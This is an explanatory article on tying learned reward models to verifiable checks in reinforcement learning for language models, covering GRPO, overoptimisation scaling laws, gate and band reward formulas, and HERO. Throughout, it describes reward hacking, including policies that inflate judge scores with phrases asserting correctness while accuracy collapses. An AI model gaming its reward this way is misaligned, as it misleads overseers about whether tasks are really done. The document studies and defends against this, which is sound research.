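# Limiting the exploitation of learned reward models by tying them to verifiable checks

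## Why combine a learned reward model with a verifiable check?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward can come from a learned reward model, which is a second neural network that estimates quality, or from a verifiable check, which is a program that compares the response with a known answer. The reward model's estimates contain errors, and training tends to steer the language model towards responses that exploit them. The check makes fewer errors of that kind, but its yes-or-no result carries little information. Anchoring uses both, but the check determines most of the reward and the reward model's score can change the total only within limits.

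### Policies, reward models and verifiers

Reinforcement learning treats the language model being trained as a *policy*, a rule for acting that assigns a probability to every possible response y given a prompt x. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. The *true objective* is what the designers want from a response, such as a correct solution with reasoning that supports it. Nobody can compute the true objective directly, so training uses the reward as a proxy.

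A *reward model* is a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers usually start from a language model, give it an output that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons and fits on one line:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

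Here r is the score, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one. σ(…) is the probability the reward model assigns to y⁺ being preferred, and the loss shrinks as the score of y⁺ rises relative to that of y⁻. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both for a given prompt doesn't change it, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. A score of 7 can therefore mean different things on different prompts, which makes these scores awkward to add to anything else.

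A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning instead of the whole response, so it can show where a solution starts to go wrong. However, it needs labels for individual steps.

A *verifier* is a procedure, usually a program, that accepts or rejects a response. In mathematics, it extracts the final answer, simplifies it and compares it with a reference; in programming, it runs tests. It returns the *verifiable reward* V, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, name two limits of such rewards. They typically need a problem with a known answer, and many of them score only the finished response, without showing which steps helped. A reward model can score a response to a new question that has no reference answer, and it can score a nearly correct response higher than a nonsensical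 one.

### How a reward becomes an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on anchoring. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current policy and collects a reward for each. It then computes an *advantage* for every response i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

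The update makes a response's tokens more probable if the response scores above the group's average (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage). A clipping rule limits how strongly a single update can push these probabilities, and another term in the loss penalises drift from a reference model.

The formula can use rewards from either source. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to one problem and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier instead rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. All eight advantages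 are therefore exactly 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update, however much the solutions differ in quality. The same happens when the verifier accepts all eight.

Prompts of the first sort are slightly too hard for the policy. A learned score looks most attractive on these prompts, because a reward model would rank the eight failures and the policy could move towards the better ones.

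Even when the verdicts differ, dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias towards prompts with little variation in correctness, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For example, if the verifier accepts one solution in eight, the division raises that solution's advantage to about +2.65. Some researchers drop the division to avoid this bias, though doing so gives less weight to the rare success on a hard problem.

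### Reward hacking and the overoptimisation curve

*Reward hacking* means raising the trained reward while the true objective stagnates or falls. It can happen because a reward model makes errors, some of them in the policy's favour, and an algorithm that searches for high scores cannot distinguish mistaken ones from those earned by quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. Human judgements would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked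 its gold score, which the optimisation never used.

The experiments optimized against the proxy reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Results for both methods share one axis, the distance d, which is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one.

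The proxy score kept rising with distance. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain from optimisation, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

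Larger proxies had smaller β, so their curves bent down later. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. As training proceeds, the policy produces text less and less like the reward model's data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The 2022 experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it treats its gold model's scores as the truth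 and so leaves out any gap between what human labellers choose and what they actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

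A more recent result concerns how far additional human comparisons can push the peak up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. They proved that the gain in true reward can never exceed

s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the ceiling. Once K has passed the logarithm, moving the policy further from its start cannot raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Doubling the ceiling that data imposes means raising 1 + 2pM to its fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion, say.

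Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fit the peak gold score well. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so it is unclear whether the law holds for reinforcement learning. If it does, collecting more preference labels is an expensive way to raise the peak gold score, and a different kind of information about correctness would be valuable.

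### What each signal gets wrong

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared verifiable checks and a learned reward model on the same responses. They then combined the two in a method called HERO, which confines the reward model's score to a narrow band around the check's verdict. For the comparison, three language models each answered 250 mathematics problems with answers that are hard to check automatically, 115 of them Olympiad questions. The team judged the 750 responses with three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which they turned into a checker by accepting every response above a threshold score.

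In the table, recall is the share of correct responses that a checker accepts, precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the checker accepts. All figures are percentages.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward (verl library) | 10.1 | 97.5 | 0.3 | 53.6 |
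| Rule: math_verify (verl library) | 68.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Rule: Math-Verify library | 38.6 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
| Language model: general-verifier | 49.5 | 89.3 | 6.3 | 70.9 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7 | 67.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2 | 72.7 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 23.9 | 74.9 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4 | 78.5 | 18.1 | 71.9 |

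The best rule accepted no incorrect responses but rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. Such a *false negative* can occur just because a list is in a different order from the reference. The strictest rule rejected nine in ten correct responses. At its lowest threshold, the reward model accepted almost all correct responses, but also nearly half of the incorrect ones (*false positives*). With the threshold raised to 7, it still accepted 18.1 percent of the incorrect responses and rejected more correct ones than the best rule did.

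As a judge of correctness, the reward model does worse than the best rule at every setting. The argument for keeping it is that it can rank responses. Tao and colleagues took the responses from one training step and measured how well the scores separated accepted from rejected responses within each group. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted response outscores a randomly chosen rejected one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median across groups was 0.92 and the mean 0.79. The reward model usually orders responses sensibly, but in 13.7 percent of groups the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance, and the scores themselves don't show which groups these are.

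The perfect precision in the table comes from 750 responses by models that were not trained against the check. A policy trained to pass the check may produce kinds of responses that the sample did not contain, so precision may be lower during training.

False negatives also harm training. Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, a short round of supervised training, then trained it on hard-to-verify problems with the rule's verdict as the only reward. During this second stage, its average on four standard mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.2 to 47.4 percent, although its results on two benchmarks of hard-to-verify problems rose from 47.1 to 54.2.

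With the reward model as the only reward, the damage on hard-to-verify data was much greater. The mean reward climbed from below 5 to over 30 within the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 0.75 at step 50 to below 0.2 by step 100 and effectively zero by step 150. On a mixture of easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify problems, accuracy collapsed later, falling from about 0.8 at step 100 to close to zero at step 150, while the reward kept rising past 35.

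On two easy-to-verify datasets, the same reward model caused no such harm over the period shown. Rewards grew more slowly, and accuracy settled at about 0.8 on one dataset and between 0.75 and 0.78 on the other. AceMath-7B-RM had been trained on problems with checkable answers, so the hard-to-verify set was less like its training data, which fits the explanation of the 2022 curves. The comparison is imperfect because the team built the hard-to-verify set from problems on which a generated solution had failed the rule check, and some of those solutions probably failed because they were wrong.

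Two details affect how much we can conclude from the collapse. The settings that Tao and colleagues list for Qwen3-4B-Base include a KL coefficient of zero, so runs with those settings had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their main results also report a respectable 79.6 percent on MATH500 for reward-model-only training on hard-to-verify data, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse or from a different run. A comparison between reward designs can depend heavily on when training stops.

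### Brakes that use no verified signal

Developers already had ways to restrain reward hacking before anchoring. The most common is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple λ of the policy's divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/λ) and then normalises them, so if two responses were equally likely at first, the one with the higher score becomes more likely, even if it is worse. A larger λ narrows the gap but cannot reverse the order. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty acted much like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters. Squashing, which passes the score through a bounded increasing function such as σ, has the same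 weakness because it limits extreme scores but keeps the responses in the same order. Ensembles do somewhat more, since averaging several reward models, or subtracting a penalty where they disagree, can cancel a mistake that only one of them makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members differed in the random seed of their original pretraining and not just of the last training stage. But the ensembles did not correct mistakes that all five members shared: policies tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants fell into formulaic answer formats. All these methods limit how much optimisation exploits the reward model's errors, but where every available score shares the same errors, they provide no information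 about which direction would have been right.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows the limit of relying on a model's judgment for reward. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a language model as judge. The judge was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability that it would answer yes. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept climbing, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". An ensemble of four judges from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

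Then they put the true answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 percent of the questions and slipped only slightly at 1 percent. The experiment used only one easy dataset, and the reward still came entirely from the judge, so the true answers could affect it only by changing the judge's score. Anchoring uses the verified answer more directly, as a term in the reward formula that the learned score cannot outweigh.

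## Which formulas keep a correct answer ahead of an incorrect one?

The training algorithm accepts only one reward per response, so a designer who has both a verdict V and a learned score s must combine them into a single number. The formula should give every response the verifier accepts a higher reward than every response it rejects, and several simple formulas do. However, a policy's verified success rate can still fall during training even when the formula meets this requirement.

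### Four ways to combine the verdict and the score

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, R = V + λs, where λ is a small positive number fixed before training. If the scores for a given prompt span a range of length L, the learned term can change the reward by at most λL, which is its *width*, w. If w is below 1, even the lowest-scoring accepted response gets a higher reward than the highest-scoring rejected one, and the *margin*, the smallest reward gap between accepted and rejected responses, is 1 − w.

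A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has no fixed range, so L has no known limit. In the collapse that Tao and colleagues recorded, the score rose by more than 25 points, which with λ = 0.1 would have been worth more than two and a half correct answers. Careful tuning of λ helps only for a while. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the best weights for a sum of imperfect scores depend on how long training lasts. Penalties need a limit too. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), for example, combines a correctness term with penalties for hacking, and such a sum keeps a correct answer ahead of an incorrect one only if the penalties on a correct response cannot exceed the reward for correctness.

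A *gate* counts the score only if V = 1. Let q be the score mapped to the range from 0 to 1, for instance by the function σ. The reward is R = V(1 + wq), so for any w, rejected responses earn 0 and accepted ones earn at least 1. But all rejected responses tie, so the learned score contributes nothing when the policy fails every attempt at a problem.

Giving rejected and accepted responses separate *bands* of reward keeps a ranking among the rejected ones. A rejected response earns w₀q and an accepted one earns 1 + w₁q. Accepted responses stay ahead whenever w₀ is below 1, whatever the width w₁ of the upper band. HERO, the method of Tao and colleagues, has this form. If both widths equal w, the formula is a weighted sum with a squashed score, V + wq, and if w₀ is zero, it is a gate.

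A *constraint* changes the optimisation problem itself. Training maximises the average score while average verified success stays at or above a floor c. The usual way to solve such a problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on falling short, and maximises

E[s] + μ(E[V] − c)

where E[…] is the average over prompts and responses. For a fixed μ, this amounts to giving each response the reward s + μV. Accepted responses all outrank rejected ones if μ exceeds the range of s, but nothing in the constraint forces μ to be that large. When success is comfortably above the floor, μ falls to zero and the policy trains on the learned score alone.

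| Form | Reward for one response | Every accepted response outranks every rejected one if | Ranks responses when all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | V + λs | λ times the range of s is below 1 | Yes |
| Gate | V(1 + wq) | w ≥ 0 (always) | No |
| Bands | w₀q if rejected, 1 + w₁q if accepted | w₀ is below 1 | Yes, if w₀ is above 0 |
| Constraint | s + μV, with μ adjusted during training | μ exceeds the range of s | Yes |

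### The Qwen2.5-Math formula

An early published case comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, which describes a family of mathematical language models from Alibaba with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, each response received the reward

r = σ(0.5 s) + (V − 1)

The value of σ is strictly between 0 and 1, so accepted responses get rewards between 0 and 1, and rejected ones get rewards between −1 and 0. As Yang and colleagues state, an accepted response therefore always gets a higher reward than a rejected one, whatever their scores.

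The margin between an accepted and a rejected response can still be very small. An accepted response with a score of −10 receives 0.0067, and a rejected response with a score of +10 receives −0.0067, a difference of about 0.013. Two accepted responses with those same scores differ by 0.987, more than 70 times as much. More extreme scores can bring the gap between the accepted and rejected responses arbitrarily close to zero.

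Such strong disagreements between score and verdict should be rare in ordinary data, because Yang and colleagues trained the reward model to score correct responses above incorrect ones. For the training data, they sampled six responses to each of 618,000 problems in English and Chinese and labelled each response by whether its final answer was correct. A wrong solution with a high score is therefore an error on the task the reward model was trained for, but reinforcement learning tends to produce such solutions.

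Yang and colleagues also restricted reinforcement learning to 66,000 problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and they sampled 32 responses to each. A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all 32 attempts in only about one in 10,000 groups. So, at least at the start of training, the reward model mostly ranked responses within groups that contained both passing and failing responses, and rarely within groups where every response failed. The published evaluations compare finished models, so they do not show how much the formula improved on V alone.

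### Why the order does not protect the average

A policy doesn't choose from a list of responses with verdicts attached. It acquires habits, such as a way of laying out a solution, that affect many prompts at once and produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Consider two habits under the Qwen2.5-Math formula:

- Habit A is right 80 percent of the time and always gets a score of 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, it earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average.
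- Habit B is right 60 percent of the time and always gets a score of 6. Since σ(3) ≈ 0.953, it earns 0.6 × 0.953 − 0.4 × 0.047 ≈ 0.55 on average.

Training favors B over A, even though every correct response still ranks above every incorrect one. B overtakes A once B's score passes about 1.7, and with a score of 6, B would beat A even if it were right only 35 percent of the time.

Ranking accepted responses above rejected ones would be enough if a policy could pick the best response to each prompt separately. The highest-reward response to any solvable problem is an accepted one, so this policy would answer every solvable problem correctly. A real model often can't identify which of its answers is right, but it can easily change a solution's length or tone. It can then get more reward by raising the reward model's score on every response than by answering a few more problems correctly.

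The possible loss has a simple limit, which follows directly from the definitions (the argument below is a derivation, not a theorem cited from the literature). Write the reward as R = V + e, where e is everything that the learned score contributes, and suppose that e varies by at most w among the responses to any one prompt. Take any class of policies, for instance all those that a given network can represent. Let π_V be the policy in the class with the highest verified success and π_R the one with the highest average reward. Write V(π) and e(π) for a policy's averages. Because π_R has the highest average reward,

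V(π_R) + e(π_R) ≥ V(π_V) + e(π_V)

and rearranging gives

V(π_V) − V(π_R) ≤ e(π_R) − e(π_V) ≤ w

So the policy that maximises R falls at most w short of the best verified success its class can reach. This bound holds wherever the reward model makes its errors. Any constant that the reward model adds to all scores on one prompt cancels out. Training doesn't have to find the exact maximum, because a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best falls short by at most w + ε.

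Narrowing the learned term in the example to w = 0.1 gives R = V + 0.1 σ(0.5 s). Habit A then averages 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 and habit B averages 0.60 + 0.095 = 0.695, so training favors A. If A has the highest success rate available, the bound implies that any habit with a higher average reward must be right at least 70 percent of the time. The actual threshold is 75 percent, because A already gets half of the learned term's maximum.

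With w = 1, the bound is uninformative, since no policy can lose more than 100 percentage points of success. No general bound for the Qwen2.5-Math formula could be much tighter. Under that formula, a policy that is right 98 percent of the time with scores of −10 gets an average reward of about −0.013, while a policy that is never right but has scores of +10 gets about −0.007, so training would push toward the second. This is an extreme case, since ordinary correct solutions are unlikely to score as low as −10.

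A gate limits the loss more tightly because a high score on a wrong answer earns no reward. Under R = V(1 + wq), a policy that is right a fraction p of the time has an average reward between p and p(1 + w). By the same reasoning, the reward-maximising policy keeps at least 1/(1 + w) of the best available success. At w = 1 that is half, where the general bound gave no protection. In the example, with q = σ(0.5 s), habit A earns 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20, slightly more than habit B, which earns about 0.6 × 1.953 = 1.17. Bands that rank the failures give up part of the gate's protection to provide a signal on hard problems.

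A small width also limits how much a good reward model can influence the policy. These bounds apply to the average reward itself, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which can widen a narrow band. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, adds terms that cancel over a whole chain of steps. It avoids the trade-off by leaving the best policy unchanged.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of how much damage a wide error can do, using a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.3085, and each of two proxy rewards overstates the true reward of some output by as much as 0.9. The first proxy overrates an output that the policy already produces often. Choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward within a limited distance of the starting policy gave a proxy reward of 0.870 but a true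 reward of about 0.042. The limit did not help because the error was so close to the starting point. The second proxy overrates rare outputs. With it, the limited search reached a true reward of 0.603, while unrestricted optimisation peaked at about 0.666 and later fell to 0.398. Keeping a policy near its starting point therefore helps against only some errors, whereas a narrow width limits the loss wherever the errors are.

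### Two recent ordering guarantees

Two papers from September and October 2026 state explicitly that their rewards keep correct responses ahead. The earlier one, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), proves a theorem that it calls "safe reward shaping". Its method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), ranks accepted solutions by their similarity to an expert solution that comes with the training problem. For each solution, GAR measures how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to each hidden activation just before the output layer, multiplies that sensitivity by the activation, and averages over the tokens to get one vector. The score b is the cosine between the response's vector and the expert's, so it lies between −1 and 1. GAR needs no separate reward model, but b is still an imperfect stand-in for good reasoning.

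The reward is a gate. With the default settings,

accepted: R = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − b̄) + p

rejected: R = p

where b̄ is the average score of the accepted responses in the same group, and p is a penalty, zero or negative, for breaking the required format. According to the theorem, an accepted response earns at least 1 once the penalty is set aside, and a rejected response earns at most 0. The proof needs only the gate and the max, which prevents the bonus from becoming negative.

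The theorem removes the penalty from the accepted response's reward before comparing it with the rejected response's full reward. The accepted response's full reward is sure to be higher only if the penalty is also smaller than 1. Zheng and colleagues call the penalty small, but their theorem doesn't limit it. In their pseudocode, a correct answer in an invalid format receives only the penalty, so its reward is no higher than that of a wrong answer in a valid format. They chose this rule because they consider a correct number without the required reasoning structure suspect. The guarantee therefore covers only responses that are both correct and well formed.

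The theorem compares individual responses and does not limit how far average success can fall. Subtracting the group average helps limit this loss. A habit that raises b equally for every accepted response in a group earns no bonus, and since b lies between −1 and 1, the average bonus among accepted responses cannot exceed 0.25. But when only some responses in a group have the habit, they still receive a larger bonus than the others.

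It is also debatable what the bonus rewards. On six training problems that had several correct methods, solutions that used the expert's method scored 0.45 on average, while correct solutions that used other methods scored 0.13. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the score detects the underlying reasoning, but it also means that the bonus favours imitating the expert over using an equally valid method.

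In training, GAR produced modest gains. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and averaged ten runs. For the larger model, single-attempt accuracy rose from 8.00 percent with ordinary GRPO to 9.17 percent with GAR on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, and from 4.50 to 6.00 percent on HMMT 2025, a student tournament. When they trained on the alignment score alone, without the outcome reward, performance fell well below the baseline, so the score was useful only in combination with that reward.

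The later guarantee uses a gate that never closes completely. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, give the policy a problem already divided into subproblems. The policy writes Python functions for the subproblems and reports a final answer, and hidden tests check the functions. If the response lacks valid tags around its parts, it earns 0. Otherwise its reward is

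R = 0.10 + 0.15S + g(0.50E + 0.75U + 0.50P + 0.05D) + 1.50Y + 0.75B

Here Y is 1 if the final answer is correct, and B is 1 if the program's output matches the reported answer, even if that answer is wrong. The other terms lie between 0 and 1. S measures whether the functions have the required signatures, E whether they run, and D whether the parts fit together. U measures how many unit tests the functions pass, and P how many property tests. The gate g is 1 for a correct final answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

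A wrong answer can earn at most 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.80 + 0.75 = 1.45. A correct answer with valid tags earns at least 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60, even if every other check fails, so it stays at least 0.15 ahead. Liu and Xie keep the gate's floor of 0.25, which multiplies the 1.80, so that the policy can still learn from a group of wrong answers which functions worked. Raising the floor to one third would let the best wrong answer tie with the worst correct one, and without any gate a wrong answer could earn up to 2.80.

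The guarantee requires valid tags and no additional reward from a teacher model. Liu and Xie add that it applies to the total reward, not to the advantages of individual tokens, because their algorithm normalises the rewards for separate pieces of code. There is also little formal guarantee here that a policy with a higher average success rate earns more. A policy that is always right but passes no other check earns 1.60, whereas one that is right 6 percent of the time and always passes the other checks earns on average about 0.06 × 4.30 + 0.94 × 1.45 = 1.62.

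That second policy is implausible, because functions that pass every hidden test will rarely lead to a wrong final answer. The extra terms in this reward are program checks, which are harder to satisfy with bad work than a learned score is. If a reward model supplied those terms with the same weights, the order would still hold, but the example would be much more plausible.

Liu and Xie trained a 9-billion-parameter model, slightly larger than most in this line of research. On 400 evaluation problems, GRPO raised final-answer accuracy from 43.25 to 67.50 percent and the share of solutions that passed every required check from 32.25 to 52.25 percent. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate or its floor.

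### Putting a floor under verified success

With a constraint, the designer specifies the lowest acceptable success rate instead of guessing a safe width, and training adjusts the penalty for falling below that rate. Suppose only habits A and B are available, training maximises the squashed score, σ(0.5 s), and success must average at least 70 percent. Only A satisfies the constraint by itself. The best permitted policy uses each habit half the time, for a success rate of exactly 70 percent and an average score of about 0.73.

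The multiplier that supports this mixture makes the two habits equally attractive:

0.5 + 0.8μ = 0.953 + 0.6μ, so μ ≈ 2.26

A slightly lower μ makes B better and drops success to 60 percent, while a slightly higher μ makes A better and raises success to 80 percent. If the floor were 55 percent, B would meet the constraint by itself, so μ would be zero and the verdict wouldn't affect the reward.

The constraint protects the average directly, which the order did not, but it guarantees nothing about individual responses. High success on easy problems can also offset poor results on hard ones. If the floor is higher than the policy can reach, μ grows without limit and the learned score stops affecting training.

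Moskovitz and colleagues developed this approach for learned and automatic scores, not for a verifier. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text-quality measures to stand in for the true objective. As either score increased, this average rose and then fell, and they call the score at which it peaked a *proxy point*. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two proxy points found separately.

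They then used the proxy points as thresholds and let the multipliers adjust during training. The two best versions kept the policy as close as possible to its starting model, one while holding the scores at their proxy points and the other while keeping them at or above those points. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had taken those weights from the best of ten initial runs. Ordinary PPO was also less stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10 percent too high or too low reduced performance. Another version, which maximised the weighted sum under upper limits, did worse than the other constrained methods, and the team suspects its optimisation was unstable.

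These results support multipliers that adjust during training, but they don't test a floor on verified success. Both scores were proxies, so the thresholds had to keep the policy from raising them past the points where they stopped being useful. Finding those points also required measuring the stand-in for the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the method with a reward model based on a language model, again applying the target to a learned score.

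Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theoretical guarantees cover only the average of the policies and multipliers over training, so the final policy may not satisfy the constraint. For example, if μ keeps oscillating around 2.26, the policy can alternate between habits A and B. Success then averages 70 percent over the run, but the finished model may be right only 60 percent of the time. The team also found that multipliers could stay high for too long after a constraint had been satisfied, so they reduced the optimiser's momentum.

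*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) addresses the same weakness and argues that nobody can average a large model's parameters as the theory requires. It replaces the moving multiplier with a penalty whose weight is fixed. The penalty is zero while the constraint holds and grows with the violation. The paper proves that, with a suitable weight, the optimal policy violates the constraint by at most a small amount ε. Its constraint limits harmfulness as measured by a learned cost model, but the idea also applies to a verifier. In the example, the penalty would be λ × max(0, 0.7 − success rate), and any λ above 2.26 would make the half-and-half mixture the best policy, so the designer wouldn't have to find an exact value. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which training may not reach.

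*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) trains models that handle both images and text to maximise correctness, subject to a limit on errors that people would find hard to detect. The limit applies to the training data annotated for this difficulty. Correct responses all receive the same reward, while incorrect ones receive a penalty that depends on how hard the error is to verify, scaled by the multiplier. Because only incorrect responses are penalised, correct ones stay ahead whatever the multiplier's value. This is the reverse of a gate, since the additional signal ranks the incorrect responses and leaves the correct ones tied. It therefore cannot favour a well-reasoned correct answer over a lucky one.

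## How well does confining the reward model to narrow bands work in training?

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) is the most detailed training test of reward bands so far. Tao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released it in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. In every comparison they reported, HERO had a higher average score than training on the verifier alone or the reward model alone. It is less clear which part of the method produced the gains, or whether the bands are what prevented reward hacking.

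### How HERO turns scores into rewards

For each prompt, HERO splits the group of responses into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set. If s is a response's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its own set, its position in the set is

t = (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The position is 0 for the lowest score and almost exactly 1 for the highest. The reward is then

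rejected: R = −a + 2a t

accepted: R = (1 − b) + 2b t

Rejected responses receive rewards between −a and a, and accepted ones between 1 − b and 1 + b. Tao and colleagues set both a and b to 0.05 for easy-to-verify training data and to 0.1 for other data. At 0.05, the learned score can change a response's reward by at most 0.1, and the margin between accepted and rejected responses is at least 0.9. The published formula allows a and b to be as large as 1, but the bands overlap once a + b exceeds 1. Accepted responses therefore always score higher than rejected ones only because the team chose small values.

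Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight responses, and a and b are both 0.05:

| Response | Verdict | Score s | Position t | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | 6 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | Accepted | 4 | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Accepted | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Rejected | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Rejected | 2 | 0.625 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | Rejected | 0 | 0.375 | −0.0125 |
| 7 | Rejected | −1 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
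| 8 | Rejected | −3 | 0 | −0.05 |

The reward model prefers response 4 to responses 2 and 3, but response 4 still earns 0.90 less than response 3.

Adding 10 to all eight scores changes none of the rewards, because the minimum and maximum also rise by 10. GRPO would cancel a uniform rise anyway. HERO also cancels a rise shared only by the rejected responses, which in a weighted sum would bring them closer to the accepted ones. However, a habit that raises the scores of only some responses in the accepted or rejected set still moves them up within that set, so training can spread the habit until every response has it.

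Rescaling also discards the size of the differences between scores. If the five rejected responses scored 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04, their rewards would be spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, as they would if the scores were 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Differences that are probably noise are stretched across the whole band. A larger ε would shrink the gaps between rewards, but Tao and colleagues describe their ε only as relatively small.

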